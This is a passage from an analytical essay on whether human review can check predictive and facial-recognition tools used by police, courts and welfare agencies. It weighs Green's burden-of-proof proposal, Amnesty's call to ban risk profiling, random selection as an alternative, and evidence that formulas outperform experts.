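When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame even if they had limited control over the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash, and the person protects the technology by taking the blame. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were needed to cool the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no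 direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

The Detroit detective fits this idea less well than the reactor's operators do. He had far more control, because he could have checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside the city. Failing to check this was over-reliance in the strict sense. Green accepts that operators should not be completely immune, but he argues that the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility, since they chose to use software with a record of poor accuracy on Black faces in the large US city with the highest share of Black residents. The complaint adds that the department had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained the detective for his job.

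One piece of Green's evidence against the chief is weaker than it looks. Green writes that Craig admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time, but the fuller quotation in Techdirt's *Detroit Police Chief Says Facial Recognition Software Involved In Bogus Arrest* (2020) shows that Craig was talking about using the software by itself, which department policy by then forbade. A high error rate in the raw output is to be expected, because nearly everyone on a list of 243 candidates must be the wrong person.

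Later events support Green better. In 2023 Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up, although she was eight months pregnant, unlike the carjacker. Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023) reports that Craig's successor again blamed the investigator. This time the police had a policy of treating a match as only a lead, but the investigator had not followed up the lead. According to the ACLU of Maryland, police in most of the known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition had received a similar warning and made the arrest anyway.

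By 2026 the count had passed a dozen and the same explanation was still common, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, faulted Florida police for treating possible matches as grounds for arrest. In November a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue the detective who had arrested him over a match, as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the man's complaint, that department's policy also treated matches only as leads. Each of these detectives may deserve the blame, but when officers in several cities keep making the same mistake against written instructions, a police chief who buys the software can foresee it.

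### Evidence first, then approval

Green's remedy puts the burden of proof on the agency for any tool with high enough stakes. The remedy has two stages, both before the agency may use the tool.

In the first stage the agency writes a report that justifies using the tool at all. Green would prohibit some uses regardless of the report, including police facial recognition and predictive policing. On facial recognition he agrees with campaigners such as Amnesty International. But he rejects a general ban on government algorithms because he thinks it would be unwise to rely on human judgement for every decision.

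For everything else, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool has passed rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness on the task in question, predicts an outcome that the agency can measure properly, and is open to inspection. COMPAS would have trouble meeting the third condition, and any tool that uses arrests as a proxy for crime would have trouble meeting the second. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless rigorous research shows that the tool helps them. Bail would be a mixed case at best, since a judge has to balance risk against liberty.

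The report must also show that people can oversee the tool and that their decisions improve with it. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory or online, where experiments are quick and nobody gets hurt, then testing the officials who would use the tool, also in a laboratory. If the agency goes ahead, it must keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green leaves the meaning of "improve" to the context and names accuracy and fairness as the usual standards. This leaves a real gap, because the COMPAS dispute showed that a tool can pass one test of fairness and fail another. An agency that picks its measure after seeing the results could probably find one that the tool passes.

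In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides. Green's model for local governments is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their proposals and answer public comments, as they already do for new regulations.

Detroit shows that the second stage can do little without the first. In September 2020, months after the Williams arrest became public, the city council voted six to three for a two-year contract to maintain the facial recognition software, although most public comments opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Detroit City Council greenlights $200,000 facial recognition contract*. Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council passes police facial recognition contract* (2020) reports that Councilmember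 James Tate said many crime victims did not feel safe and wanted the police to have every available tool. That is a legitimate reason for an elected official to give. But police assured the city that new policies would prevent wrongful arrests, and nobody had to produce evidence that officers would follow them before the contract was approved, less than three years before Woodruff's arrest.

Williams's lawsuit led to some duties for the department itself. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists training for officers, an audit of old cases and approval by two supervisors before a detective seeks a warrant. Green would have reason to doubt the extra approvals, which add more of the kind of human review that has failed before. Another rule looks stronger because it depends less on the detective's scepticism about the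 software. A match and a line-up identification are never enough for an arrest warrant, even together, so the detective has to document independent evidence. But this rule has no obvious equivalent for a forecast of what a defendant will do next year.

### The argument in four premises

Green does not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but the route from over-reliance to a bar can be reconstructed like this:

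1. The tool's errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
2. Reviewers do not reliably correct those errors.
3. Nobody can repair the tool enough to solve the problem.
4. Decisions made without the tool would be no worse.

If all four are true, the agency gains nothing from the tool that could justify its unequal errors, and should stop using it.

Whether a bar helps depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. In the earlier invented example, a decision-maker who approved 80% of flags unexamined left 180 false flags per thousand innocent people in group A and 360 in group B. Suppose that officials without the tool would wrongly flag 170 per thousand in group A and 300 in group B. Barring the tool would then help both groups. But if they would wrongly flag 300 and 500, a bar would harm both groups and widen the gap between them, even though the tool is biased, the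 reviewers are careless and nobody can fix either problem.

Disputes about predictive tools are usually about one of these premises. ProPublica's critics deny the first, at least on the measure they prefer. The legislators behind most of Green's 41 documents deny the second or simply assume it is false. Developers who hope that better data or a statistical correction will be enough deny the third, though label bias makes their case hard to prove. People who would keep the tools and change the reviewer's job may accept that the second premise is true now, but they think better design can make it false. Many of them also deny the fourth.

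Supporters of an outright ban on some uses can accept every premise of this argument. They think it restricts too little, because it would permit a tool whose errors were equal across groups or whose reviewers were excellent. Green partly agrees. He warns that effective review would make an unjust use of algorithms harder to oppose, so he wants some uses ruled out before anyone looks at the evidence on review.

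For the uses that remain, he doesn't try to prove the second and fourth premises about each tool. He presumes that human review doesn't work until the agency shows that it does, and he also requires the agency to show that decisions are better with the tool. A tool is therefore barred only until the agency has shown both.

### Would unaided officials pass?

Judges did not have to prove that their intuition worked before they could sentence people. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made a similar point in Loomis when it noted that decisions such as how long supervision should last had often depended on a judge's intuition or a corrections officer's standard practice. Green himself cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If unaided officials would fail the same test, barring the tool may mean using the worse of two flawed methods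 simply because it is older.

Green answers that the agency has to show that officials decide better with the tool than without it, so weak unaided decisions make the test easier to pass. He adds that rules still constrain officials' discretion when they have no algorithm, and that an agency that rejects a tool can pursue other reforms. A shared tool also produces correlated errors, which counts in favour of unaided officials.

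The comparative test is a good answer once somebody has made the comparison. Until then the default applies, and Green's default is to have the human decide alone. That seems reasonable for a new tool, since the agency that wants the change is best placed to test it. It is harder to defend when a court has used the tool for ten years, because removing it is also an untested change. The most convincing evidence would come from a randomised trial like the one in Utah, but such a trial gives real judges the tool. A bar with no exception for trials would therefore block the evidence needed to lift it. Green's sequence avoids this only by letting laboratory results justify the first real use.

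The other serious objection is the cost of testing. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and four years later the state still had not completed a validation study, which is simpler than testing how judges respond to scores. A rural county would struggle to do either. Justice Abrahamson acknowledged that trial courts have many demands and few resources, but she thought they should still explain their use of the tool.

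Counties that use the same tool could share the cost of the main experiments. Each county would still need to monitor its own decisions because, as Green notes, officials' responses to a tool depend on how their office introduces it.

Skipping the test can also be expensive. Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). That is more than the $220,000 the council had approved for two years of maintenance, and an ACLU lawyer had warned the city about "ruinous liability" before the vote. But an agency pays only if the victim finds out what happened. Clare Garvie, a lawyer who studies police use of facial recognition, told CBS News that accused people almost never learn that the technology played a part in their case. A defendant jailed because of a false risk score is even less likely to win damages,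 since nobody can show what they would have done if released. Most of the harm from an untested tool therefore falls on the people it wrongly flags and never appears in the agency's budget, so an agency that decides for itself whether testing is worth the expense will tend to test too little.

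## The case for banning some uses outright

Green's bar on a tool would usually end once the agency showed that human review works, but some campaigners want certain uses banned permanently. In June 2026 the human rights group Amnesty International called on all states to ban risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. Risk profiling means estimating how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule, in order to choose whom to check or punish.

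Supporters of a ban argue that officials trust the scores too much, and that singling someone out for scrutiny does harm before any official has reviewed the case. Better review would address the excessive trust, but even perfect review would not prevent the harm of being singled out.

### What Amnesty would prohibit

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) proposes a ban that would apply whether or not a human makes the final decision. In policing and criminal justice, it would cover predictions about people, groups and places, including predictions of reoffending, so both COMPAS and the PSA would be banned. In migration, it would cover estimates of whether a visitor will overstay a visa. In social security, it would cover scores for future fraud and attempts to detect past fraud from personal characteristics. The ban would include hand-written rules as well as machine learning,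 so an agency could not avoid it by choosing simpler software. This goes well beyond the few narrow bans already in law. Amnesty International's press release, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, adds that authorities should stop the development, production and sale of these systems until legislation is in place.

In other areas, Amnesty asks for safeguards such as transparency, redress and a say for the people affected. It singles out the three areas because official decisions there can change the course of someone's life, and because authorities have long watched some groups there more closely than others. The boundary is open to question, since the ban would not cover a tool that helps employers reject applicants, although losing out on a job can hurt more than having a benefit claim checked.

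The ban would not stop agencies from acting on facts about an individual. If an employer reports a different income from the one on a worker's tax return, the tax office could ask for documents. Police could look for someone who matches a witness's description. In both cases the agency acts because of something this person may have done, whereas a risk profile picks people because they resemble others who broke a rule.

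Amnesty contrasts welfare fraud detection with credit card fraud detection. A bank compares a payment with the cardholder's own habits, and can phone to ask whether the payment was genuine. A welfare agency that looks for "anomalies" usually compares a household with other households, so an unusual living arrangement looks suspicious even if the family has always lived that way.

### Can anyone measure the risk of fraud?

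Amnesty surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications and consulted academics, some of whom were more hopeful about prediction. It did not investigate new individual cases. One of its main conclusions is that risk cannot be observed or measured. An agency cannot directly observe a person's propensity to commit fraud, so it has to predict something it can record, such as an incorrect claim. But fraud requires intent, and telling a deliberate lie from an honest mistake can take years and a court case. A tool trained on incorrect claims will therefore treat people who struggle with forms as potential fraudsters.

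Taken literally, the point about measurement would also count against weather forecasts. Nobody can observe a 30% chance of rain, but forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days they give that figure. An agency could test a benefit tool the same way if the tool predicted overpayments and its scores were labeled that way, though records good enough for the test are hard to find.

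Those records depend on whom the agency has checked before. Amnesty reports that the Dutch tax authorities treated high healthcare costs as suspicious and so checked chronically ill people more often. As in policing, this creates a feedback loop, which can make a tool look accurate when tested against the agency's own files.

Amnesty concludes that a valid risk profile for crime or benefit fraud is not a realistic goal. That seems right for deliberate fraud, but it is less convincing for overpayments, because an agency could thoroughly check a random sample of claims and find out how many were wrong, whatever the claimants intended.

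### Weak review and late review

Like Green, Amnesty argues that officials tend to defer to scores or lack the time to check them. In Serbia's welfare system, Amnesty also found officials who could not override notifications they considered plainly wrong.

Its report also describes VioGén, which Spanish police use to score the risk of repeat violence against women who have reported an attacker. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reason to agree with most scores, so this alone does not prove over-reliance. A leaked judicial document is more worrying because it shows that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had received a score of low or non-specific risk.

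Green's temporary ban would be enough if weak review were the only problem. A permanent ban needs a reason that would still hold if reviewers caught every mistake.

Amnesty's reason is that human review comes too late. By then the software has chosen whom to investigate, and officials are treating those people as suspects. In the earlier invented example, a tool flagged 200 innocent people in group A and 400 in group B. A perfect reviewer would clear all 600, but only after they had been investigated, and group B would still have had twice as many investigations as group A. In the formula for human review, the harm of selection depends only on *f*, the share of innocent people whom the tool flags, so the reviewer cannot reduce that harm.

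The harm of being unfairly selected for investigation depends on what the investigation involves. If a clerk rereads a file for ten minutes and the claimant never hears about it, the harm is slight. If the agency delays a payment or sends inspectors to the claimant's home, it can be severe. Amnesty would answer that a state must justify unequal treatment even when each instance is small. As Amnesty describes human rights law, the state needs a legitimate aim, a method that works, no less discriminatory alternative, and a benefit that outweighs the harm. Differences in treatment based on race require "very weighty reasons", and saving money is not enough. Amnesty accepts that reducing fraud is a legitimate aim, so much of the argument depends on whether a fairer method would achieve it.

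The argument about selection applies to some tools better than others. A fraud tool determines who comes to an investigator's attention, whereas a bail tool scores defendants whom the police have already arrested and whose cases a judge must decide anyway. A high PSA score harms a defendant only if it affects the judge's decision, so the case against bail tools has to rest mostly on over-reliance and poor prediction. VioGén's score helps police decide how much protection a woman needs. Amnesty's proposed ban appears to cover VioGén too, since it predicts reoffending, but without it police would still have to decide whom to protect first.

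### Where the harm arose in three scandals

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal brought down the government in January 2021. According to Amnesty, from 2013 the tax authorities used a model that compared each new application with past ones they had classed as correct or incorrect. Applications that more closely resembled the incorrect ones got higher risk scores. Not having Dutch nationality counted as a risk factor, and a high score made an investigation more likely.

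*Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, supports the charge of discrimination. This temporary state commission on discrimination and racism, set up partly because of the scandal, reports that using nationality, including dual nationality, affected how often and how intensively parents faced fraud checks and repayment demands. The tax authorities also followed a rule of thumb, "high benefit, high risk". Parents with the lowest incomes were entitled to the highest benefits, so the rule directed suspicion at the poorest families.

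Biased selection was therefore a central part of the scandal. Deference to the scores may have made the damage worse, but the damage could have happened without it, because the authorities punished many parents harshly for minor errors or missing paperwork. An investigator who ignored the score and read the file carefully could still have found a missing document and applied the same harsh rule. Gentler rules would have spared many families from ruin even with the biased model, although parents without Dutch nationality would still have faced more checks.

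A later Dutch case is a clearer example of biased selection. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to help choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from home. Students with a migration background were more likely to be checked, and in 2024 DUO apologised for indirect discrimination. The state commission adds that DUO had not properly examined the alternatives to its algorithm.

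Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to score benefit applicants from at least 2013. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that the system disproportionately flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds, low incomes or no degree. Amnesty, which supported their work, reports that the Swedish data protection authority then opened an investigation and that the agency shut the system down. The journalists' findings cover who came under investigation, but not whether investigators went on to accept wrong flags.

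Amnesty's examples also include Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly accused about 400,000 people on benefits of misreporting their income. A royal commission condemned it in 2023. But Robodebt is better evidence for human review than for a ban on prediction. It was an automated calculation that applied rigid rules to the employment income people had declared, not a prediction. No compliance officer intervened, so over-reliance by a reviewer cannot explain the errors. The scheme also doesn't fit Amnesty's own definition of risk profiling well, because it claimed to find discrepancies in each person's income, and the ban would allow that kind of check.

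### A presumption against prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Princeton and Microsoft, makes a case that extends beyond policing and welfare tools. It defines predictive optimization as the use of decision-making systems, such as COMPAS, in which machine learning predicts future outcomes about individuals. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and argue that the systems fail to deliver on those promises because of seven recurring shortcomings.

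Four of the seven objections to these tools weaken the claim that they lead to accurate decisions. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a defendant may be likely to miss court, but cash bail would not help. The tool may also predict a proxy, such as arrest, instead of the outcome people care about. It may be trained on people who differ from those it later scores. Finally, much of what happens in a person's life depends on events that cannot be predicted from any data.

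A tool may be unfair because it works worse for some groups, and adjusting the software does not solve this. Giving people a real chance to contest a decision takes staff time, which reduces the savings from using the tool. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score without changing what the score is supposed to measure.

Few of these flaws are unique to software. A judge without a score also has to guess about the future, and may also be thinking of arrests when trying to predict crime. The flaws count against a tool because its developer claims that it does better than the judge. Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws cancel the claimed benefits and are hard to fix technically. They therefore regard any such tool as illegitimate by default, unless its developer can explain how it avoids them. Without this rule, the people being scored would have to prove the same flaws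 again for each new product, usually with much less information than the developer has. A companion post, *AI cannot predict the future*, contains a rubric of 27 questions based on the seven critiques, for campaigners challenging a tool and developers checking their own.

This position is weaker than Amnesty's because a developer can overcome the presumption. It also differs from Green's because Wang and colleagues want the developer to defend the use of prediction itself, not just the human review of it. A hospital with excellent reviewers could fail their test if its tool predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it. A police tool might pass both their test and Green's and still fall under Amnesty's ban.

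In 2025, the Dutch police's own scientific advisory board took a view close to Amnesty's. According to Amnesty, the board advised the force to stop trying to predict individual criminal behaviour, partly because it was often unclear how well the predictions worked. Police leaders called the advice understandable but rejected it, saying they could not ignore developments in AI.

### Random selection as a substitute

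If agencies may not use risk scores, they need another way to decide whom to check. In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme advised the Dutch government to stop its current and planned data-driven profiling and either select people at random or check everyone. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the advice, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that government bodies have increased their use of profiling in recent years. Amnesty also recommends random selection. It and the commission did not reach this view entirely independently, because the experts who commented on the commission's draft included two Amnesty employees, along with a member of the tax authorities' staff.

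An example shows what an agency would gain and lose. Suppose 10,000 people receive a benefit, the agency has overpaid 2% of them, and it can check 500 of them. Random checks will find about 10 overpayments. A tool whose flags are right 6% of the time will find 30. Now suppose 2,000 of the recipients belong to group A and 8,000 to group B, and overpayments are equally common in both. The tool directs 350 of its 500 checks at group A, and its flags are right equally often in each group.

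| | Random selection | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found | 10 | 30 |
| Fruitless checks, group A | 98 | 329 |
| Fruitless checks, group B | 392 | 141 |
| Fruitless checks, total | 490 | 470 |

The tool is wrong in 94% of the cases it flags, but it still finds three times as many overpayments as random selection would. It can therefore produce the large numbers of false positives that Amnesty complains about and still be quite useful to the agency. Random selection leads to slightly more fruitless checks, so anyone who objects only to bothering innocent people should prefer the tool.

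The case for random selection is that it spreads those checks evenly. Under the tool, about 17% of the correctly paid people in group A are checked, compared with fewer than 2% in group B. Random selection brings both figures to 5%. It also produces better records. The tool finds 21 of its 30 overpayments in group A, so a fifth of the recipients appear responsible for most of the problem, although both groups have the same overpayment rate. An agency that trained its next tool on those results would build that false difference into it.

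Random selection ignores everything about a person, so it does not treat anyone as an individual, though people sometimes defend it on that ground. It does give everyone an equal chance of being checked, and an official can truthfully tell those selected that the choice implies no suspicion.

### The price of lost detection

*Voortdurend de racismekaart trekken kan heel racistisch zijn* (Bomhoff, 2026), an opinion column hostile to the proposal, calls it a hard demand to check everyone or, if that is too expensive, to take a completely blind sample. A defender of profiling can calculate what that demand would cost. In the example, random selection misses 20 overpayments that the tool would have found. If a check costs €60 and the average overpayment is €1,500, the tool's 500 checks cost €30,000 and recover €45,000. Random checks cost the same but recover €15,000, so the agency loses money.

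The agency could find 30 overpayments by making 1,500 random checks, but 1,470 of those checks would find nothing. People in group A would face about 294 of these needless checks, slightly fewer than the 329 they face with the tool, while the number for group B would rise from 141 to 1,176. At that level of detection, random selection would bring equality mainly by needlessly checking many more people in group B. This seems to me a serious objection wherever checks are burdensome.

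Supporters of random selection can question whether the tool does better than chance. An agency can know this only if it also checks a random sample, and the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme found that evidence for the effectiveness of profiling is often missing, especially in comparison with random checks. If the tool's real hit rate were 3%, it would find 15 overpayments instead of 30, and the same €30,000 in spending would recover only €22,500.

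The commission also argues that catching more offenders is too narrow a goal, because the purpose of enforcement is to get people to follow the rules. People who expect no checks may take more risks. In the example, if the overpayment rate in group B rose from 2% to 2.25%, there would be 20 more overpayments, equal to the tool's entire advantage. But the commission presents this only as a theoretical possibility, and overpayments could instead fall if people in group A became more careful. The effect is also limited to deliberate cheating, since people who misunderstand a form do not respond to the odds of a check.

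Another answer is to pay for more checks. Amnesty cites research, including *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that adding resources can be more efficient than using predictions to ration them, even when the predictions are accurate. In this example, adding checks would not be more efficient, because each extra random check costs €60 and recovers €30 on average. A supporter of the ban would then have to argue that equal treatment is worth the loss, as Amnesty does when it says that states must guarantee equality even when it costs more.

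Checking everyone avoids selection, but 10,000 checks by hand would be far too expensive here, so an agency would probably automate them, for instance by comparing every claim with income records. That treats people equally only if the comparison is sound. Robodebt's automated check made the same kind of mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

Neither substitute transfers easily to policing. Random stops still intrude on people who have given no cause for suspicion, and no court could choose at random whom to jail before trial. In these settings, a ban would leave officials to rely on evidence about the individual and on their own judgement, which may be no better than the scores.

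The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission, does not rule out profiling forever. If the government insists on continuing, the commission wants it to show in advance that each use is necessary and proportionate and has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects. It also wants a central regulator to make the assessment, because an agency that examines only its own tool cannot see whether the tax office, the student grants agency and the police are all checking the same people.

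## The case for keeping the tools

A judge in a county that bans bail scores still has to predict who will come back to court. People who would keep predictive tools expect such predictions to be worse without them, but they disagree about how much officials should be able to override a tool. Some would give officials the authority, time and training to catch its mistakes. Others think officials mostly add mistakes of their own, and would let them intervene rarely or never.

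### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, wants stronger review. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so signing every file is not enough. The EDPS takes four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the system must let the reviewer step in and override it, and the reviewer must have the information needed to judge its output, be free in practice to disagree with it, and have "fitting intentions", which means trying to protect the people affected. The EDPS also says employers should choose reviewers who know the field, train them, allow enough time for each case and make sure nobody fears the consequences of an override.

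Poland's job centres met few of these conditions. From 2014 to 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

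Such a case is weak evidence about whether people can review an algorithm, since hardly anyone there was in a position to try. Supporters of stronger review therefore blame most failures on bad implementation, some of which can be fixed quickly. Managers can lift a ban on overrides, for example. In the EDPS's examples, the organisation has usually withheld something the reviewer needed, and it could have supplied most of those things.

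Getting reviewers to aim for fairness is harder than giving them more time. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Extra time would probably not have changed this behaviour.

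The EDPS also suggests ways to keep reviewers alert. One comes from airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. An agency could similarly plant files with known errors and measure the share its reviewers catch, which is the *c* in the earlier formula. This would work for mistakes of fact, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. Planting a wrong forecast is much harder, because an estimate of a 20% risk is not wrong just because the defendant missed court.

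### Bad implementation or an impossible job?

The EDPS quotes a 1983 warning from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that counts against its own position. Bainbridge observed that firms install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task", and Green makes nearly the same complaint.

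Whether Bainbridge is right about risk scores depends on what the reviewer checks. Sometimes the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A clerk can find out whether a tool used the wrong person's record, and a caseworker may know that a family's circumstances changed last week. A judge who tries to improve on the PSA's forecast using the same nine facts has no such advantage, however much time and authority the court provides. Better conditions could therefore plausibly make review of the facts effective, but they are less likely to make a second opinion on the forecast useful.

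Blaming the implementation also risks explaining away every failure, because no office will meet all the conditions perfectly. Testing the idea requires finding offices that come close and counting the errors their reviewers catch. The EDPS asks for standard measures of how well oversight performs, and experiments on remedies already supply some evidence.

Good review is expensive too. If an agency receives 10,000 flags a year and spends three minutes on each, it needs 500 hours of staff time. At 45 minutes each, it needs 7,500 hours, or roughly five full-time employees. If the agency bought the tool to save money, good review may use up the savings. It could review only a sample, as the EDPS discusses, but people outside the sample would get no protection before the decision takes effect.

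The EDPS still wants systems that violate fundamental rights prohibited outright, and it would reject software that claims to read emotions in job interviews, however good the reviewers are. It also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, much as Green does. It therefore disagrees with Green mostly about how much to expect from a well-supported reviewer.

### Formulas against experts

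People who would limit the reviewer can cite older research. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts about a person mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them, as the PSA does when it adds up points. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on the same question, such as whether students would succeed in training or whether prisoners would violate parole. In all but one, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts.

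Later research mostly supported Meehl, though the advantage of rules was modest. A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The rules did substantially better in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. When the two are about equally accurate, a rule may still be preferable because it is cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

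Inconsistency seems to be a large part of the experts' problem. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used the diagnoses of 29 clinicians to build a formula imitating each one. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same information more consistently. They would also have copied any consistent prejudice in the clinicians' judgements, so consistency alone makes decisions more accurate without making them fair.

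Meehl thought people should sometimes override a formula. If a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But if people can override it whenever they think they have found such an exception, they may do so far too often. The natural policy is to let officials override the formula for rare, checkable facts that it leaves out, but not for a general feeling about the person. Whether judges actually limit their overrides in this way is an empirical question.

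Supporters of keeping the tools can also argue that improving a tool can do more good than human review. By the earlier formula, a reviewer who examines a fifth of a tool's false flags and catches a tenth of those examined removes only 2% of all false flags. A programmer who improved the tool enough to cut false flags by 5% would do more good, and the improvement would apply to every case.

### Finding and correcting bias

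Bias is also easier to measure in an algorithm than in a person. An auditor can run a tool on 10,000 old files, change one fact in each and run it again. The same test wouldn't work on a judge, who would remember the cases. Asking judges to explain their decisions is no substitute, because their explanations might be sincere but mistaken. ProPublica needed only a county's scores and arrest records to show that COMPAS's false positive rates differed by race. An agency that finds such a gap can change an input or a cut-off for everyone at once. Retraining hundreds of officials might take years and have little effect.

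This advantage depends on access, which companies such as Northpointe limit. An audit based on arrest data also inherits the label bias in that data, and the agency must still choose which kind of fairness to aim for.

A tool may even be less biased than the people whose decisions it learned from. Suppose recruiters usually reject applicants from little-known universities but occasionally let one through, perhaps because they are tired. If those applicants do well at interview, the algorithm's training data will include evidence that the recruiters were wrong. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, by the economist Bo Cowgill, models this process. In the model, tools bring the largest gains where human decisions are inconsistent as well as biased, and the larger the bias, the less inconsistency is needed to correct it. Cowgill expects tools to reduce bias rather than eliminate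 it, because eliminating it requires extreme conditions.

This finding is compatible with Glickman and Sharot's because the two algorithms learned from different data. Their network learned to predict people's inconsistent answers about faces, so the inconsistency only added noise, and the network exaggerated the bias in those answers. The hiring algorithm learns from how applicants later performed, and inconsistent recruiters give it a wider range of applicants to learn from. An agency that trains a tool on its caseworkers' past decisions should therefore expect it to exaggerate their bias, while training it on independently checked outcomes offers some chance of avoiding this.

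### The New York bail simulation

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, point out that even experienced judges find it hard to predict who will miss court, because people deal badly with probabilities. The best-known evidence that an algorithm could outperform them also comes from New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on the city's past cases and simulated using its ranking of defendants to decide who went to jail. In the simulation, the city could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. They also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

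"Crime" in those headline figures means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. In the simulations, every category of crime also fell, including violent crime.

Some of the evidence against the judges comes from observed outcomes rather than simulation. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. Leniency alone does not explain this, because the judges also jailed many people with much lower predicted risk.

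The simulated gains are less certain, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The simulation estimated this from the behavior of released defendants with similar records and charges. Suppose judges release 80 of 100 defendants whose files look alike, and eight of those 80, or 10%, miss court. The simulation would then estimate that two of the 20 jailed defendants would also have missed court. But the judges may have jailed those 20 because they had talked about leaving the state, which the data do not record. The true number might then be 12, and releasing them would be much riskier than the simulation suggests.

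Court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this problem. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, of whom 14 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 out of 100, of whom 10 miss court. The algorithm then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because all 90 were released, the records show which of them missed court. If six of the ten did, only eight of the remaining 80 did, so the algorithm would have released as many people as the strict judge with two fewer missing court.

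This check can show that an algorithm is better than a strict judge at choosing which additional people to jail, but not that it could safely release people whom even lenient judges detained. The projected 41.9% drop in the number of people jailed depends partly on such releases, so it deserves more caution than the claim that judges often jail the wrong people.

The simulation also left out judges, and its gains come from following the algorithm's ranking every time. A court that only shows judges a score may gain much less. The study is therefore better evidence for limiting reviewers' discretion than for the common practice of giving judges advice, which field trials test directly.

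Later work on New York bail gives a reason not to remove judges altogether. Ashesh Rambachan found that at least a fifth of the judges he studied made systematic prediction mistakes. Yet he concluded that fully replacing judges "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Automation might help a city that mainly wants people to turn up in court, but not one that mainly wants to avoid needless jailing.

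### A duty to automate

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that people should have a right to demand automation, and institutions a duty to provide it, wherever it outperforms humans. Lobel thinks the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention as a matter of justice. Legislators tend to do the opposite, requiring a human where the stakes are highest. Lobel argues that if the machine is more accurate, a human does the most damage in those high-stakes decisions.

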